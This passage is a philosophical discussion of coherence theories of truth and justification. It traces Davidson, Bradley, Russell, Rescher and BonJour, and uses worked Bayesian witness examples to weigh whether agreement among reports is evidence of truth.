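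Davidson later thought that his emphasis on coherence had been misplaced. He had used the word "coherence" mainly to deny that anything except a belief can justify a belief. He wrote that coherence is "nothing but consistency", and that people's beliefs are bound to be largely consistent, because a state that clashed with most of what a person believed would not count as a belief. His main thesis was that belief is by nature mostly true. He also withdrew the claim that coherence yields correspondence. He had argued since 1969 that nothing can usefully be said to correspond to a sentence, but in 1983 he still thought some talk of correspondence was justified, because an account of truth for a language has to relate words to objects. He later considered this a mistake. He also said that calling his view a "theory" had been "a plain blunder", because he did not think that truth could be explained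 in terms of anything more basic.

Because of these changes, Davidson's argument gives little support to defining truth as coherence. He answers the objection from rival systems by appealing to the causes of beliefs in a world that people share, and he relies very little on consistency.

Sumpter (2026) makes the same point about statistics in *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling*. Bayesian statisticians represent beliefs as probabilities and call them coherent if they obey the rules of probability, so that nobody who bet on them could be certain to lose. Sumpter argues that a system of beliefs must also satisfy charity and triangulation. In his example, a woman finds a notebook of consistent calculations about a football team's shots and goals. Nothing in it mentions football, so however coherent the calculations are, she can't tell from them what anyone believes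 about the game.

Sumpter uses these constraints to explain how statisticians choose a prior, the set of probabilities they assign before looking at new data. Coherence permits almost any prior. He treats consulting experts as a form of charity, because statisticians who do this assume that the experts are mostly right. He treats using data from similar cases as a form of triangulation.

The notebook illustrates Davidson's argument well, but the advice about priors goes beyond it. Davidson's charity is a condition for understanding people at all, while a statistician consults football experts because she thinks they know more about football than other people. Suppose one analyst starts out believing that the team scores with about one shot in ten, and another that it scores with about three in ten. Both analysts' beliefs are coherent, and each understands exactly what the other means by "shot"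 and "goal". Davidson's constraints rule out neither estimate, so the analysts will have to count shots and goals to find out whose is closer.

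## Observation as a constraint on coherent systems

The two analysts can settle their disagreement by counting shots and goals because neither controls the result. Coherentists have tried to rule out rival systems in a similar way, by requiring a system to fit what people perceive and remember. This seems to exclude the story of Bishop Stubbs's hanging, since nobody saw it happen. But the coherentist then has to explain why perceptions count for more than inventions. If the explanation is that perceptions usually agree with the facts, the coherentist is relying on the correspondence theory.

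### Joachim's appeal to experience

Joachim relied on experience for his claim that only one system could be fully coherent, since he identified the significant whole with "an organized individual experience". He used "experience" to mean the experiencing together with whatever a person experiences, rather than a series of sensations. He admitted that the word was unsatisfactory but could not find a better one.

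Joachim did not think that having an experience was enough to make it true. A worshipper may feel that Baal is the only Lord as immediately as most people grasp that blue differs from red, but Joachim thought the immediacy proves nothing in either case. The conviction about Baal is false because it does not survive when people critically examine their moral and religious experience and try to form it into a system.

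Russell replied in *Philosophical Essays* that "experience" is ambiguous. In one sense, people can experience the proposition that Bishop Stubbs was hanged. They have seen bishops and gallows, and they can picture him on the gallows without believing it, as they picture the events of a novel. Russell called this mere apprehension. It cannot help anyone choose between systems, because fiction supplies as much of it as history does. In the other sense, to experience something is to apprehend a truth. This sense would exclude the hanging, but the coherentist would then be using particular truths to build the coherent whole that is supposed to explain what truth is.

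Russell's two options leave out perceptual beliefs that may be false. Someone who sees a straight stick in water and believes it is bent does more than picture a bent stick, but he does not apprehend a truth. A coherentist could start from the beliefs people find themselves with when they look around, without assuming that any particular one is true. Bradley worked out this alternative two years after Russell's paper.

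### Bradley's fallible data

Bradley was also answering G. F. Stout, the editor of the journal *Mind*. Stout (1908), in *Immediacy, Mediacy, and Coherence*, denied that coherence works as a test of what people perceive and remember. He held that to think at all, people must know some facts immediately, without inferring them from anything else. On his view, coherence without immediate knowledge would be like a lever without a fulcrum, because inference can pass support from one belief to another only if some belief already has support.

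In "On Truth and Coherence" (1909), Bradley agreed that all the material of knowledge comes from sensation and feeling. People cannot work out in advance what they will perceive, and they have to keep returning to perception to check old beliefs and acquire new ones. But he denied that this makes any judgement of perception infallible.

Bradley accepted that a feeling is not itself mistaken, but held that a judgement about it becomes fallible as soon as it is definite enough to use. He suggested asking what a supposedly infallible judgement would allow us to contradict. If someone has two feelings at once, he can deny that these feelings never occur together, but this tells him almost nothing about the world. To report a usable observation, he has to say something like "I am here and now having this sensation". If "I" refers to a person with a past, the judgement depends on memory. If "here"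 and "now" refer to a definite place and time, he may be wrong about either. If the words mean less than this, he has not reported a particular fact.

Bradley also rejected the comparison of knowledge to a building that collapses if its foundations are removed. In a passage that Stern quotes, he calls the foundation "provisional merely". Inquirers have to trust some perceptions at the start, but these may later turn out to be errors in light of others.

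Bradley held that the credibility of an observation depends partly on who made it and in what conditions, and partly on how well it fits with what we already accept. Someone who first hears of a furry animal that lays eggs may reasonably suspect a mistake. After repeated sightings and several specimens, maintaining this suspicion would mean rejecting so many other observations that it is easier for them to change their beliefs about mammals. Bradley treated memory and history in the same way. He considered the execution of Louis XVI practically certain, because treating it as an error would upset so many of his other beliefs. It would take a great deal of new evidence to make him reconsider.

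Bradley admitted that he could not imagine all his accepted perceptions and memories turning out to be false, since he would then have no ordered world left. This is consistent with each of them being fallible, just as any ticket in a lottery may lose although they cannot all lose. It also gives Bradley a partial answer to Stout, because perceptions and memories as a body can provide the fulcrum even if no single one is beyond correction. But he still needed to explain why they should have this role when a large body of daydreams does not.

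### Why not an invented world?

Discussing Russell's Stubbs example, Bradley conceded that the invented hanging and the attested natural death might fit equally well with the rest of his beliefs if he considered each alone. But he thought the choice was between general principles. One is to trust memory, and the testimony of people who seem to perceive the world as he does, unless there is a special reason for doubt. Another is to accept mere fancy as fact in cases like this. Bradley argued that anyone who followed the second principle consistently would end up with a much less orderly world, if it had any order at all.

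The observation constraint is a good answer to someone who proposes to believe a single invented story. It is less effective against the novelist in Russell's 1912 book, whose invented past fits everything people now know, because he can trust every memory and every piece of testimony and still invent whatever they leave open.

Bradley also considered a more ambitious rival, an invented world more orderly than the real one and so large that its inventor could explain away the perceived world as a minor, illusory part of it. Bradley replied that a system, by which he meant a body of knowledge that is as wide as possible as well as consistent, must take in all possible material. The inventor therefore cannot include only the fancies he likes. If he includes a world in which Stubbs was hanged for murder, he must also include one in which Stubbs became a pirate and one in which he never existed.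 Bradley thought that these opposing fancies would cancel one another and leave the perceived world intact. Nobody can cancel a perception in this way, because nobody can produce a contrary perception at will. Bradley added that the real world contains far more detail than any fancy.

In *Mr. Bradley on Truth and Reality*, a 1914 review of Bradley's essays, the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad asked how Bradley could know that the fancies would cancel one another. Perhaps perceptions would cancel some of the fancies and leave others standing. Suppose an invented history contradicts what people perceive, and a second invented history contradicts the first. We could let the two inventions cancel each other and keep the perceptions, or let the perceptions and the first invention cancel each other and keep the second. Coherence gives no reason to prefer either pairing. If Bradley says the perceptions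 do in fact survive, Broad replies that Bradley is relying on a mere fact, which Bradley thought philosophers should not do.

Bradley said that if his criterion did not exclude invented worlds, he would change it and call true whatever best orders the data of immediate experience and perception. He did not think he would need this change, but Broad's objection suggests that he did. The new criterion gives perceptions priority from the start, so invented ideas can no longer outweigh them, though an inquirer can still reject any individual perception.

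Broad agreed with much of Bradley's attack on infallible perceptions, but his main complaint was that a coherent system needs principles as well as data. If we accept that coherence is the test of truth only because this claim coheres with our other judgements, the argument is circular. The same problem arises for the logical principles we use to decide whether a system is coherent. Russell had made a similar point about the law of contradiction, and Broad extended it to probability.

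Stout had claimed that one proposition can guarantee another without receiving any support in return. Bradley replied in a footnote that a proposition always receives some support, however small, from a consequence that agrees with what we know. For example, "it rained all night" implies "the lawn is wet", so finding the lawn wet supports the claim about the rain. If p implies q, then the probability of p once we know q is

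P(p given q) = P(p) / P(q).

If rain has a probability of 0.2 and a wet lawn has a probability of 0.5, finding the lawn wet raises the probability of rain to 0.4. Broad pointed out that this works only if both propositions already have probabilities above zero before anyone considers how they fit with other propositions. It also requires a rule of probability that we must accept on grounds other than coherence. Bradley can accept both requirements and still reject infallible observations, but he can't then claim that coherence alone accounts for the increase.

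### Rescher's procedure for conflicting data

Bradley gave no exact method for deciding which perceptions to reject. Rescher supplied one in 1973. His inquirer starts with data, some of which contradict one another. Each datum is a "truth-candidate", a claim that the inquirer presumes to be true but has not yet accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists truth-candidates among the devices that coherentists use to give beliefs close to experience a special role.

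The inquirer cannot draw conclusions from all the data at once, because the data may conflict, and in ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything. He first finds the maximally consistent subsets of the data, meaning those to which he cannot add another datum without contradiction. Unlike a maximally consistent set drawn from all the sentences in a language, such a subset can leave many questions open.

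Suppose that a historian has three reports about Stubbs. According to a diary, he attended a dinner in Oxford (p). According to a newspaper, he attended a dinner in London (q). A friend recalls that he did not go to both (not both p and q). The historian can accept any two of these reports consistently, but not all three, so there are three maximally consistent subsets:

| Subset | What follows about the dinners |
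|---|---|
| p, q | He attended both |
| p, not both p and q | He attended only the one in Oxford |
| q, not both p and q | He attended only the one in London |

Each of the three subsets implies "p or q", so the historian can accept that Stubbs attended at least one of the dinners. They have no stronger implication in common, because together they cover every way "p or q" could be true.

To learn more, the historian has to rank the reports by plausibility. If the newspaper's report q ranks lowest, he chooses the subset that omits it and concludes that Stubbs went to the Oxford dinner and not the London one. If the friend's recollection ranks highest and the diary and newspaper tie, two subsets remain, and he can conclude only that Stubbs attended exactly one dinner. Accepting whatever most subsets contain would not help. Each report belongs to two of the three subsets, so the historian would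 have to accept all three reports, which cannot all be true.

With this procedure, inquirers can reason from conflicting observations without first identifying any that must be true. But the result depends heavily on the ranking. Each separate pair of contradictory reports doubles the number of maximally consistent subsets. These subsets agree about everything that is not in dispute, and only the ranking can decide between them where they differ. If someone entered every sentence of a consistent novel as a datum and ranked these sentences above all others, the procedure would select the novel.

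Rescher therefore has to exclude the novel by his choice of data or by how he ranks them. The obvious method for a historian is to rank sources by how often they have been right. This is legitimate in a test of truth, though it would be circular in a definition, because "right" here means "true". Rescher offered the procedure as a test and defended it by its practical success, so the circularity does not affect him.

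### Observation in a definition of truth

Someone who defines truth as coherence might still adapt Bradley's fallback position by holding that a proposition is true if and only if it belongs to the system that best orders everything people perceive and remember.

This definition can avoid Russell's charge that coherentists rely on the ordinary notion of truth to select their system. It can describe perceptions as beliefs that people acquire without inferring or choosing them, whether or not those beliefs are true. Beliefs formed in nightmares also meet this description, but they cohere poorly with one another and with waking beliefs, so the best system would probably treat most of them as errors.

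But a novelist can invent perceptions as well as events, such as the perceptions of two hundred people who watch the hanging. If the coherentist says that only perceptions people actually had should count, he faces the difficulty that Ayer and Walker found in the appeal to belief.

Like Young's theory, the definition leaves questions open when there is no evidence either way. Suppose a blindfolded man seals a red or black ball in a box, and a fire destroys the box and the ball before anyone looks. To settle whether "the ball was red" is true, the coherentist could add the perceptions that someone would have had if she had opened the box in time. But whether she would have seen red depends on the colour of the ball, and a correspondence theorist will say that the colour itself made the statement true or false.

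### BonJour's account of observation

BonJour was a coherentist only about justification, so he did not have to solve these problems. He did have to explain why coherent beliefs are likely to correspond to the facts. In *The Concept of a Metajustification in the Epistemology of Laurence BonJour*, Lindberg (1993) calls this a pressing problem for BonJour's *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985).

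BonJour considered three objections to his theory. According to the alternative coherent systems objection, if coherence is enough for justification, people would be equally justified in believing any of countless incompatible systems. The input objection is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so beliefs could be fully justified even if the world had no influence on them. The truth objection is that a coherentist who accepts a correspondence theory has no reason to expect coherent beliefs to be true. BonJour thought that any theory of justification has to supply such a reason, in the form of an argument that people who follow its standards are at least likely to arrive at the truth. Hauptli (2013) reproduces the passage where BonJour says this in *Lectures on Bonjour’s The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 8*.

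BonJour's answer to all three objections begins with what he called cognitively spontaneous beliefs, which simply occur to a person without inference or a decision to have them. *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* quotes his example of a man who looks at his desk and finds himself believing that there is a book on it of a certain size, a roughly rectangular shape and a specific shade of red.

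A foundationalist might say that the man's visual experience justifies this belief. BonJour denied this in 1985. He held that the world outside the man's beliefs causes the spontaneous belief, but that only his other beliefs can justify it. The justification goes roughly as follows:

1. I have a spontaneous visual belief that there is a red book on the desk.
2. I am close to the desk, the light is good and my eyes are working normally.
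3. Spontaneous visual beliefs about such things are usually true in these conditions.
4. So there is probably a red book on the desk.

The man need not go through these steps consciously, but they must be available to him. Each premise also needs support from his other beliefs. For example, he relies on introspection for premise 1 and on what he has learned about eyesight for premise 3. So the belief about the book is an observation because of how he came to have it, but its justification still depends on coherence.

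A man who disliked what he saw could protect his other beliefs by deciding that all his senses are unreliable. BonJour added the Observation Requirement to prevent this. Under this requirement, a person's empirical beliefs can be justified only if they include laws that attribute high reliability to a reasonable variety of his spontaneous beliefs. The requirement does not specify which kinds of spontaneous belief are reliable, and he can still reject any particular one, but he cannot ignore observation altogether.

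### The argument from long-run stability

Anyone can invent a rival history that is coherent today, but because this requirement makes him take new spontaneous beliefs seriously, he cannot ensure that it will stay coherent. If his history places a city where there is really a lake, he will form beliefs that conflict with it when he walks there. Bradley had made a similar point when he said that nobody can produce perceptions at will, but BonJour drew a further conclusion from what happens over time.

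Suppose that a person's beliefs stay coherent over a long period, with few major revisions, while he continues to satisfy the Observation Requirement. BonJour thought that this needs an explanation. If the beliefs were badly wrong about the world, new observations would probably conflict with them eventually. He argued that the best explanation is that the world regularly causes true spontaneous beliefs, and that the person's other beliefs also correspond to it. The longer the period, and the more coherent and stable the beliefs, the more likely this explanation is to be true.

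A calculation shows why the length of time matters. Suppose that an inaccurate set of beliefs has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing with each new observation, that an accurate set has a 99 per cent chance, and that the observations are independent. The chance of agreeing with all of fifty observations is then 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent, for the inaccurate set and 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent, for the accurate one. The calculation also shows why BonJour required stability. Someone who revises their beliefs after every surprise can stay coherent for ever, so their coherence is no evidence that their original beliefs were right.

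The argument works well against careless inventions, but not against a false hypothesis that predicts the same observations as the true one. The usual example is an evil demon who gives people the same perceptions an ordinary world would. Their beliefs would then be as stable as they are now. BonJour replied that such a hypothesis is less likely to begin with. A demon could have produced countless sequences of perceptions, most of them chaotic, and we can explain why he produced this one only by crediting him with a very specific purpose.

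This reply is not convincing as it stands. An ordinary world could also have been arranged in countless ways, including chaotic ones, and we explain our perceptions by supposing that it is arranged in a very specific way. BonJour needed some reason, independent of all observation, to think that a demon with the right purpose is less likely than a world with the right laws, and it is hard to see where a coherentist could get one. As Broad had said of Bradley, the argument requires probabilities that do not come from coherence.

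Knowing that one's beliefs have been stable is also a problem. A person would have to remember what he believed years ago and how well it stood up to observation. These memories are among his present beliefs, and an inventor can include similar ones in his story. The inventor might describe a man who has held the same beliefs about a lakeside city for thirty years and has visited it every summer.

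### BonJour's return to foundationalism

BonJour came to accept that the alternative systems objection also applies to his account of observation. As long as only a person's own beliefs establish that he has spontaneous beliefs and satisfies the Observation Requirement, indefinitely many rival systems contain corresponding beliefs and describe a different world. In the lakeside story, the man believes that he was standing in good light, that he spontaneously formed the belief that there was a tower by the water, and that such beliefs are usually true. He can go through all four steps of BonJour's justification and conclude that there is probably a tower.

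BonJour could say that the spontaneous beliefs of the man at the desk occurred, whereas those in the story never did. But this appeals to something other than coherence. The philosopher Susan Haack had argued that the Observation Requirement is ambiguous on this point. On one reading, a person satisfies it by believing that his spontaneous beliefs are reliable, which is compatible with coherentism but does not ensure that the world has any influence on what he believes. On the other, experience must actually produce the spontaneous beliefs. This ensures that the world has some influence, but it makes justification depend on more than relations among beliefs. When BonJour gave up coherentism, Haack welcomed his admission that it cannot make experience relevant to justification.

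Stern lists papers from 1999 and 2001 in which BonJour defends foundationalism instead. In them, BonJour argues that a person who sees a red book is aware of the visual experience itself and can tell directly whether his belief fits it. The experience can therefore justify the belief without help from other beliefs. Davidson argued that this is impossible because sensations have no logical relations to beliefs. BonJour answers that a description can fit or fail to fit an experience even though the experience is not itself a belief.

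A smaller change would have been enough to distinguish the man at the desk from the man in the story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that theories such as Rescher's and the early BonJour's may be better classified as weak foundationalism, depending on what special role they give to beliefs close to experience. Weak foundationalists typically hold that coherence can add to the slight justification beliefs already have, but cannot create justification from nothing. On this view, each spontaneous belief about the desk has some credibility because of how it arose, and agreement with other beliefs can increase it, whereas the invented beliefs about the lakeside city have no initial credibility to increase.

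## When agreement between reports is evidence of truth

BonJour's early theory required agreement to make beliefs credible even when none of them had any credibility on its own, which weak foundationalists think is impossible. Philosophers have mostly debated this using the example of witnesses who tell the same story, because they can calculate how strongly the witnesses' agreement supports the story.

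### Lewis's witnesses

In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), the American philosopher C. I. Lewis introduced the example of fairly unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Lewis held that their agreement can make the story highly probable, even if it was improbable to begin with and each report confirms it only slightly. Truthful witnesses would agree without any coincidence, but a witness who isn't telling the truth could tell any of a huge number of stories. Lewis compared the chance that several such witnesses would tell the same one to the chance of repeatedly drawing the only white marble from a very large collection.

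Lewis held that agreement between reports is evidence of truth only if the witnesses are independent and each report has some initial credibility. If independence were not required, he remarked, unreliable reporters could create evidence for a story by meeting beforehand to agree on it. He required initial credibility because he wanted to justify our reliance on memory, and he thought that no amount of agreement among memories would make them credible if they carried no presumption of truth at the start.

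BonJour accepted the first condition and rejected the second. He argued in 1985 that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement makes the only available explanation that they are telling the truth. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says Lewis's own example shows that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required".

### A calculation with ten suspects

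Suppose one of ten suspects committed a crime, and each is equally likely to be guilty before anyone testifies. Each witness names one suspect. With probability r, the witness knows who did it and says so. Otherwise the witness picks one of the ten at random.

If Smith is guilty, a witness may name him from knowledge or by chance, so the probability of this is r + (1 − r)/10. If Smith is innocent, a witness can name him only by chance, with probability (1 − r)/10. When r is 0.2, these probabilities are 0.28 and 0.08.

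Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives the probability that Smith is guilty after one witness names him:

P(guilty given report) = P(guilty) × P(report given guilty) / P(report)

= (0.1 × 0.28) / (0.1 × 0.28 + 0.9 × 0.08) = 0.28.

If a second witness independently names Smith, 0.28 and 0.08 each appear twice in the calculation:

(0.1 × 0.28²) / (0.1 × 0.28² + 0.9 × 0.08²) ≈ 0.58.

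Before any witness reports, the odds that Smith is guilty are 1 to 9. A witness is 3.5 times as likely to name him if he is guilty as if he is innocent, so each independent report that names him multiplies the odds by 3.5.

| Witnesses who name Smith | r = 0.2, independent | r = 0.2, later witnesses copy the first | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
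| 4 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

If r is 0, witnesses are just as likely to name Smith when he is innocent as when he is guilty. Each report then multiplies the odds by 1, so even a thousand agreeing witnesses leave the probability at 0.1. A copier's report also leaves the probability unchanged, because once the first witness has named Smith, the copier will name him too, whether or not he is guilty. Even partial copying greatly weakens the evidence from agreement. If the second witness copies the first witness half the time and otherwise answers independently, their agreement raises the probability to only about 0.32.

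Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, explains that the calculation requires the reports to be conditionally independent, meaning that once we fix whether Smith is guilty, one witness's report makes no difference to the probability of the other's. The reports can still be related, because if one witness names Smith, we should think it somewhat more likely that he is guilty, and therefore that the next witness will name him too. In the example with r = 0.2, the probability that the second witness names him rises from 0.1 to about 0.14. Two witnesses who have never met can violate conditional independence, for example by relying on the same mistaken newspaper article.

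The calculation also supports Lewis's comparison with the marbles. With a hundred suspects instead of ten, and r still at 0.2, agreement between two witnesses raises the probability of guilt to about 0.87, because witnesses are much less likely to agree by chance.

But Lewis was wrong to claim that we need not know how credible the witnesses are, so long as they have some credibility. Four agreeing witnesses are enough to make Smith's guilt more than 90 per cent probable when r is 0.2, but it takes 46 when r is 0.01. Olsson therefore objects that a person who knows only that his memories have some credibility can't tell whether they agree enough for him to rely on them.

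### Can agreement create credibility?

In this example BonJour's claim is false, and the result does not depend on the number of suspects. If a report leaves the probability of Smith's guilt unchanged, the witness is equally likely to make it whether or not Smith is guilty. Given conditional independence, two such reports are also equally likely either way, so together they leave the probability unchanged too. Michael Huemer published an argument of this kind in 1997.

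Olsson extended it to witnesses who report different things. Suppose Helen says that Robert has a gun, and Peter says that Robert is a professional criminal. The two claims fit together well. But if neither report is evidence for its own claim, together they do not make it any more likely that Robert is an armed criminal.

When several strangers tell the same detailed story, it is reasonable to suspect that they saw something only if they might have, and if r is 0 they did not. BonJour's mistake is understandable, because anyone who heard them would have that suspicion. If we allow a small chance that each witness knows the truth, and suppose that witnesses who don't know it guess at random, each report has a little credibility before we compare it with the others.

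*Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy 2014) shows that the impossibility proofs do not apply when witnesses also agree on incidental details. Suppose each witness has a 10 per cent chance of being truthful and a 90 per cent chance of being a liar, who names one of the nine innocent suspects at random. A witness then names Smith with probability 0.1 whether or not he is guilty, so the accusation has no initial credibility. Now suppose two witnesses both name Smith and both add that the culprit dropped a green umbrella. If liars choose such details at random from a hundred possibilities, the probability that Smith is guilty rises from 0.1 to about 0.92, because two liars would rarely invent the same detail and the witnesses are therefore probably truthful.

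This is an exception to the rule that worthless accusations stay worthless when combined, but it does not help BonJour much, because each report has some initial credibility about the umbrella. Even one witness's mention of an umbrella makes it more likely that the culprit dropped one.

Huemer later withdrew his objection to coherentism. He explains in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* that the independence condition was meant to exclude witnesses who confer, and that a weaker condition can exclude them too. The weaker condition requires only that, once the first witness has named Smith, the second is more likely to name him if Smith is guilty than if he is innocent.

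Witnesses could meet the weaker condition in the following artificial case. Suppose a street lamp works one night in ten. If Smith is guilty, both witnesses name him when the lamp is lit and neither does when it is dark. If he is innocent, each names him with probability 0.1, independently of the other. Each witness is equally likely to name Smith whether or not he is guilty, so one report alone doesn't change the probability of his guilt. But if both name him, it rises from 0.1 to about 0.53. These witnesses also meet Lewis's own definition of independence, which covered only the case in which the story is false. His definition was therefore too weak to support his criticism of agreement without credibility.

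In the street lamp case, Smith's guilt becomes slightly more probable, at about 0.11, if neither witness names him. Huemer shows that this always happens when individual reports have no effect and the weaker condition holds. He assumes that coherentists would not want the witnesses' agreement in not naming Smith to count as evidence against him.

To avoid this, Huemer redefines a report without credibility. On his definition, one witness's accusation lacks credibility if it leaves the probability of guilt unchanged when the other witness does not support it. Agreement can then raise the probability of guilt without shared silence also raising it.

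This does not save BonJour's claim against Lewis. Suppose we have heard only the first witness. If the second also names Smith, Smith's guilt will be more probable than it was at the start, and if he does not, it will be exactly as probable as it was then. The probability now must be an average of these two figures, weighted by how likely each outcome is, so it must already be higher than it was at the start. A report that lacks credibility on Huemer's definition therefore has some on Lewis's.

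According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher William Roche reads BonJour as requiring only that a single report leave the probability of what it says at 0.5. With ten suspects, such a report would raise the probability that Smith is guilty from 0.1 to 0.5, which Lewis would count as a great deal of credibility. Ted Poston argues instead that the result against BonJour depends on the probabilistic framework and does not apply to Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence. But a coherentist who gives up that framework needs another way to show that coherent beliefs are likely to be true.

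### A larger and less probable story

Even when reports have some initial credibility, making a story more coherent may not make it more probable. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that it often makes the story less probable. Adding a belief that explains the others can make a set of beliefs more coherent, but the added belief could itself be false, so the larger set is less likely to be entirely true.

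The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their argument with an animal called Tweety. Suppose Tweety is one of 100 animals in a zoo, of which 50 are birds. Of the birds, 45 can fly, four are penguins and one is an ostrich. None of the other animals can fly. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together badly, but adding "Tweety is a penguin" makes them fit much better, raising the coherence score on Shogenji's measure from about 0.18 to about 3.6. Yet the probability that all the claims are true falls from 0.05 to 0.04, because the zoo has five flightless birds and only four penguins.

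In *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, Merricks (1995) accepts this reasoning about whole sets of beliefs but thinks we should ask whether coherence makes particular beliefs more likely to be true. People want true beliefs, and someone who only wanted to avoid false ones could do so by believing almost nothing. By Klein and Warfield's standard, adding new evidence could never make a set of beliefs better justified, whatever theory of justification one accepted.

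Merricks applies this to Klein and Warfield's own example. A detective believes that a man named Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness says she saw him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that the witness saw Dunnit's identical twin. Adding the belief about the twin makes the detective's set of beliefs more coherent but also more likely to contain a mistake. Yet the belief that Dunnit is the murderer has become more probable, and Merricks points out that none of the detective's original beliefs has become less probable.

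Luc Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that Klein and Warfield had used the wrong probabilities. If we know about Tweety from reports, the probability of each story should take those reports into account. Suppose that three people independently answer questions about Tweety, and that each is four times as likely to say yes when the answer is yes as when it is no. After two of them report that Tweety is a bird and cannot fly, the probability that both claims are true is about 0.17. After the third reports that Tweety is a penguin, the probability that all three claims are true is about 0.39, so the larger story is now more probable than the smaller one was after two reports.

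Charles Cross, in *Coherence and truth conducive justification* (1999), also concludes that Klein and Warfield's argument does not refute BonJour's theory. According to Olsson, Cross's reason is that BonJour relied on long-run stability and the Observation Requirement as well as coherence.

### The impossibility results

These replies leave open whether a more coherent set of reports is always more probable when the reports are independent and each has some initial credibility. According to *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, the coherence theory of justification relies on the common-sense idea that, other things being equal, we may be more confident in a story the more coherent it is. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of coherence makes this idea true in every case. Olsson gave a different proof in his book *Against Coherence* (2005). Huemer (2006), in a review of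 *Against Coherence*, lists four assumptions behind Olsson's proof:

- Each source has some initial credibility.
- The reports are conditionally independent.
- The degree of coherence depends only on the probabilities of the propositions reported and their combinations.
- "Other things being equal" means holding fixed every factor that is independent of coherence, such as the reliability of the witnesses.

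The example of the suspects shows the idea behind the proof. In one case, two witnesses name the same person from a list of ten suspects. In another, they name the same person from a list of a hundred. The probability that this person is guilty depends on r:

| | Ten suspects | A hundred suspects |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| r = 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

When r is 0.2, agreement on one name out of a hundred gives the higher probability, because it is so unlikely to happen by chance. When r is 0.02, the same agreement gives the lower probability, because the reports are too weak to make up for the low starting probability. Shogenji's measure always ranks agreement on one name out of a hundred as more coherent, which is wrong when r is 0.02, and a measure with the opposite ranking would be wrong when r is 0.2.

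The Glass–Olsson measure avoids this problem because it gives the maximum score of 1 whenever witnesses agree completely, as they do in both cases. But Olsson found another case that it ranks wrongly. Two witnesses report that a die landed on one. In a second group, 99 witnesses report this, while one says only that it landed on one or two. The pair is more coherent on this measure, although the larger group is better evidence that the die landed on one. Bovens and Hartmann prove, using sets of three propositions, that which of two sets is more probable can change with the reliability of the witnesses.

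A critic may object that other things are not equal in the example of the suspects, because each person starts with a probability of 0.1 on one list and 0.01 on the other. Bovens and Hartmann hold fixed the initial probability that all the reported propositions are true together. Huemer thinks that we should also hold fixed the initial probability of each proposition separately. Bovens and Hartmann's theorem then no longer follows, and a higher score on Shogenji's measure does go with a higher probability. But the result becomes nearly trivial, because when the individual probabilities are fixed, a Shogenji score can rise only if it becomes more probable that all the propositions are true together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that coherentists who keep adding such conditions may end up making coherence a guide to truth by definition.

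Huemer's objection to the third assumption is more useful to someone worried about rival systems. When two witnesses independently tell the same improbable story, their agreement supports it, but one witness repeating the story adds no support. The propositions reported are the same in both cases, so a coherence measure based only on those propositions must give both the same score. Huemer concludes that coherence can depend on where the reports came from. Most coherentists think of coherence as a relation between the contents of beliefs, so accepting his conclusion would greatly change their theory.

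Other philosophers accept the proofs and look for a weaker connection between coherence and truth. In *The defeasible nature of coherentist justification* (2007), Staffan Angere argues that coherence can indicate probability, though not infallibly. In Angere's computer simulations, the more coherent of two sets, by almost all the established measures of coherence, was usually also the more probable. Hartmann and Trpin have since proposed a measure that they say tracks truth better than its competitors. They argue that coherence is likely to be our best guide to truth when we lack more direct evidence.

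These weaker claims are enough for a philosopher like Bradley, who wanted only a fallible test. But how often such a test works depends on the cases it is applied to, so a simulation in which most sources are independent and credible is little evidence of how well the test would work in a world where most aren't.

### Comparing the sources of rival systems

Rival systems can be equally coherent but differ in probability because their sources are not equally credible. Suppose three independent witnesses all name Smith and three others all name Jones, again from a list of ten suspects. If r is 0.2 for the first group and 0.05 for the second, the probability of guilt is about 0.79 for Smith and 0.07 for Jones. A single report from the first group is only about 2.3 times as strong as one from the second, but three reports from each group make Smith about twelve times as likely as Jones to be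 guilty. If both groups were equally credible, Smith and Jones would be equally likely to be guilty, however coherent each story was.

This explains why a novelist who invents two hundred witnesses to Bishop Stubbs's hanging adds no evidence that he was hanged. All two hundred reports come from the novelist, who would write them whatever had happened to Stubbs. They are like copies of one witness's testimony, where r is 0 for that witness. A diary, a newspaper report and a friend's letter about his natural death may be no more coherent as a story, but each writer could have found out what happened.

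The same idea gives a better way to compare two communities than counting their believers or beliefs. If everyone in one community learned the age of the Earth from a single text, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the text itself. Another community may rely on several measurement methods whose errors are unconnected. Agreement between those methods is strong evidence, even if only a few people have used them. A member of the first community can accept this principle and still deny that the measurements are independent or credible, so the communities would have to investigate how each belief arose.

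Such investigations rely on other beliefs, and for the most basic sources it is hard to find any beliefs that do not depend on the source being investigated. Olsson complained that neither Lewis nor BonJour had shown that the reports of our faculties are independent. Memories, in particular, influence one another, since someone who remembers one thing is more likely to remember other things that fit with it. Huemer replies that Lewis and BonJour may still have explained how our beliefs could be justified, which may be enough if the sceptic has to prove that they are not justified. This reply does not help us choose between the ordinary world and BonJour's demon, because a person's perceptions would agree equally well in either case.

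A philosopher who defines truth as coherence cannot use initial credibility to choose the specified set, because the definition would then be circular. A source has initial credibility if it is more likely to make a report when the report is true than when it is false, so the definition of truth would rely on truth. Ranking sources by how often they have been right would make the definition circular in the same way.

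## Comprehensiveness and the end of inquiry

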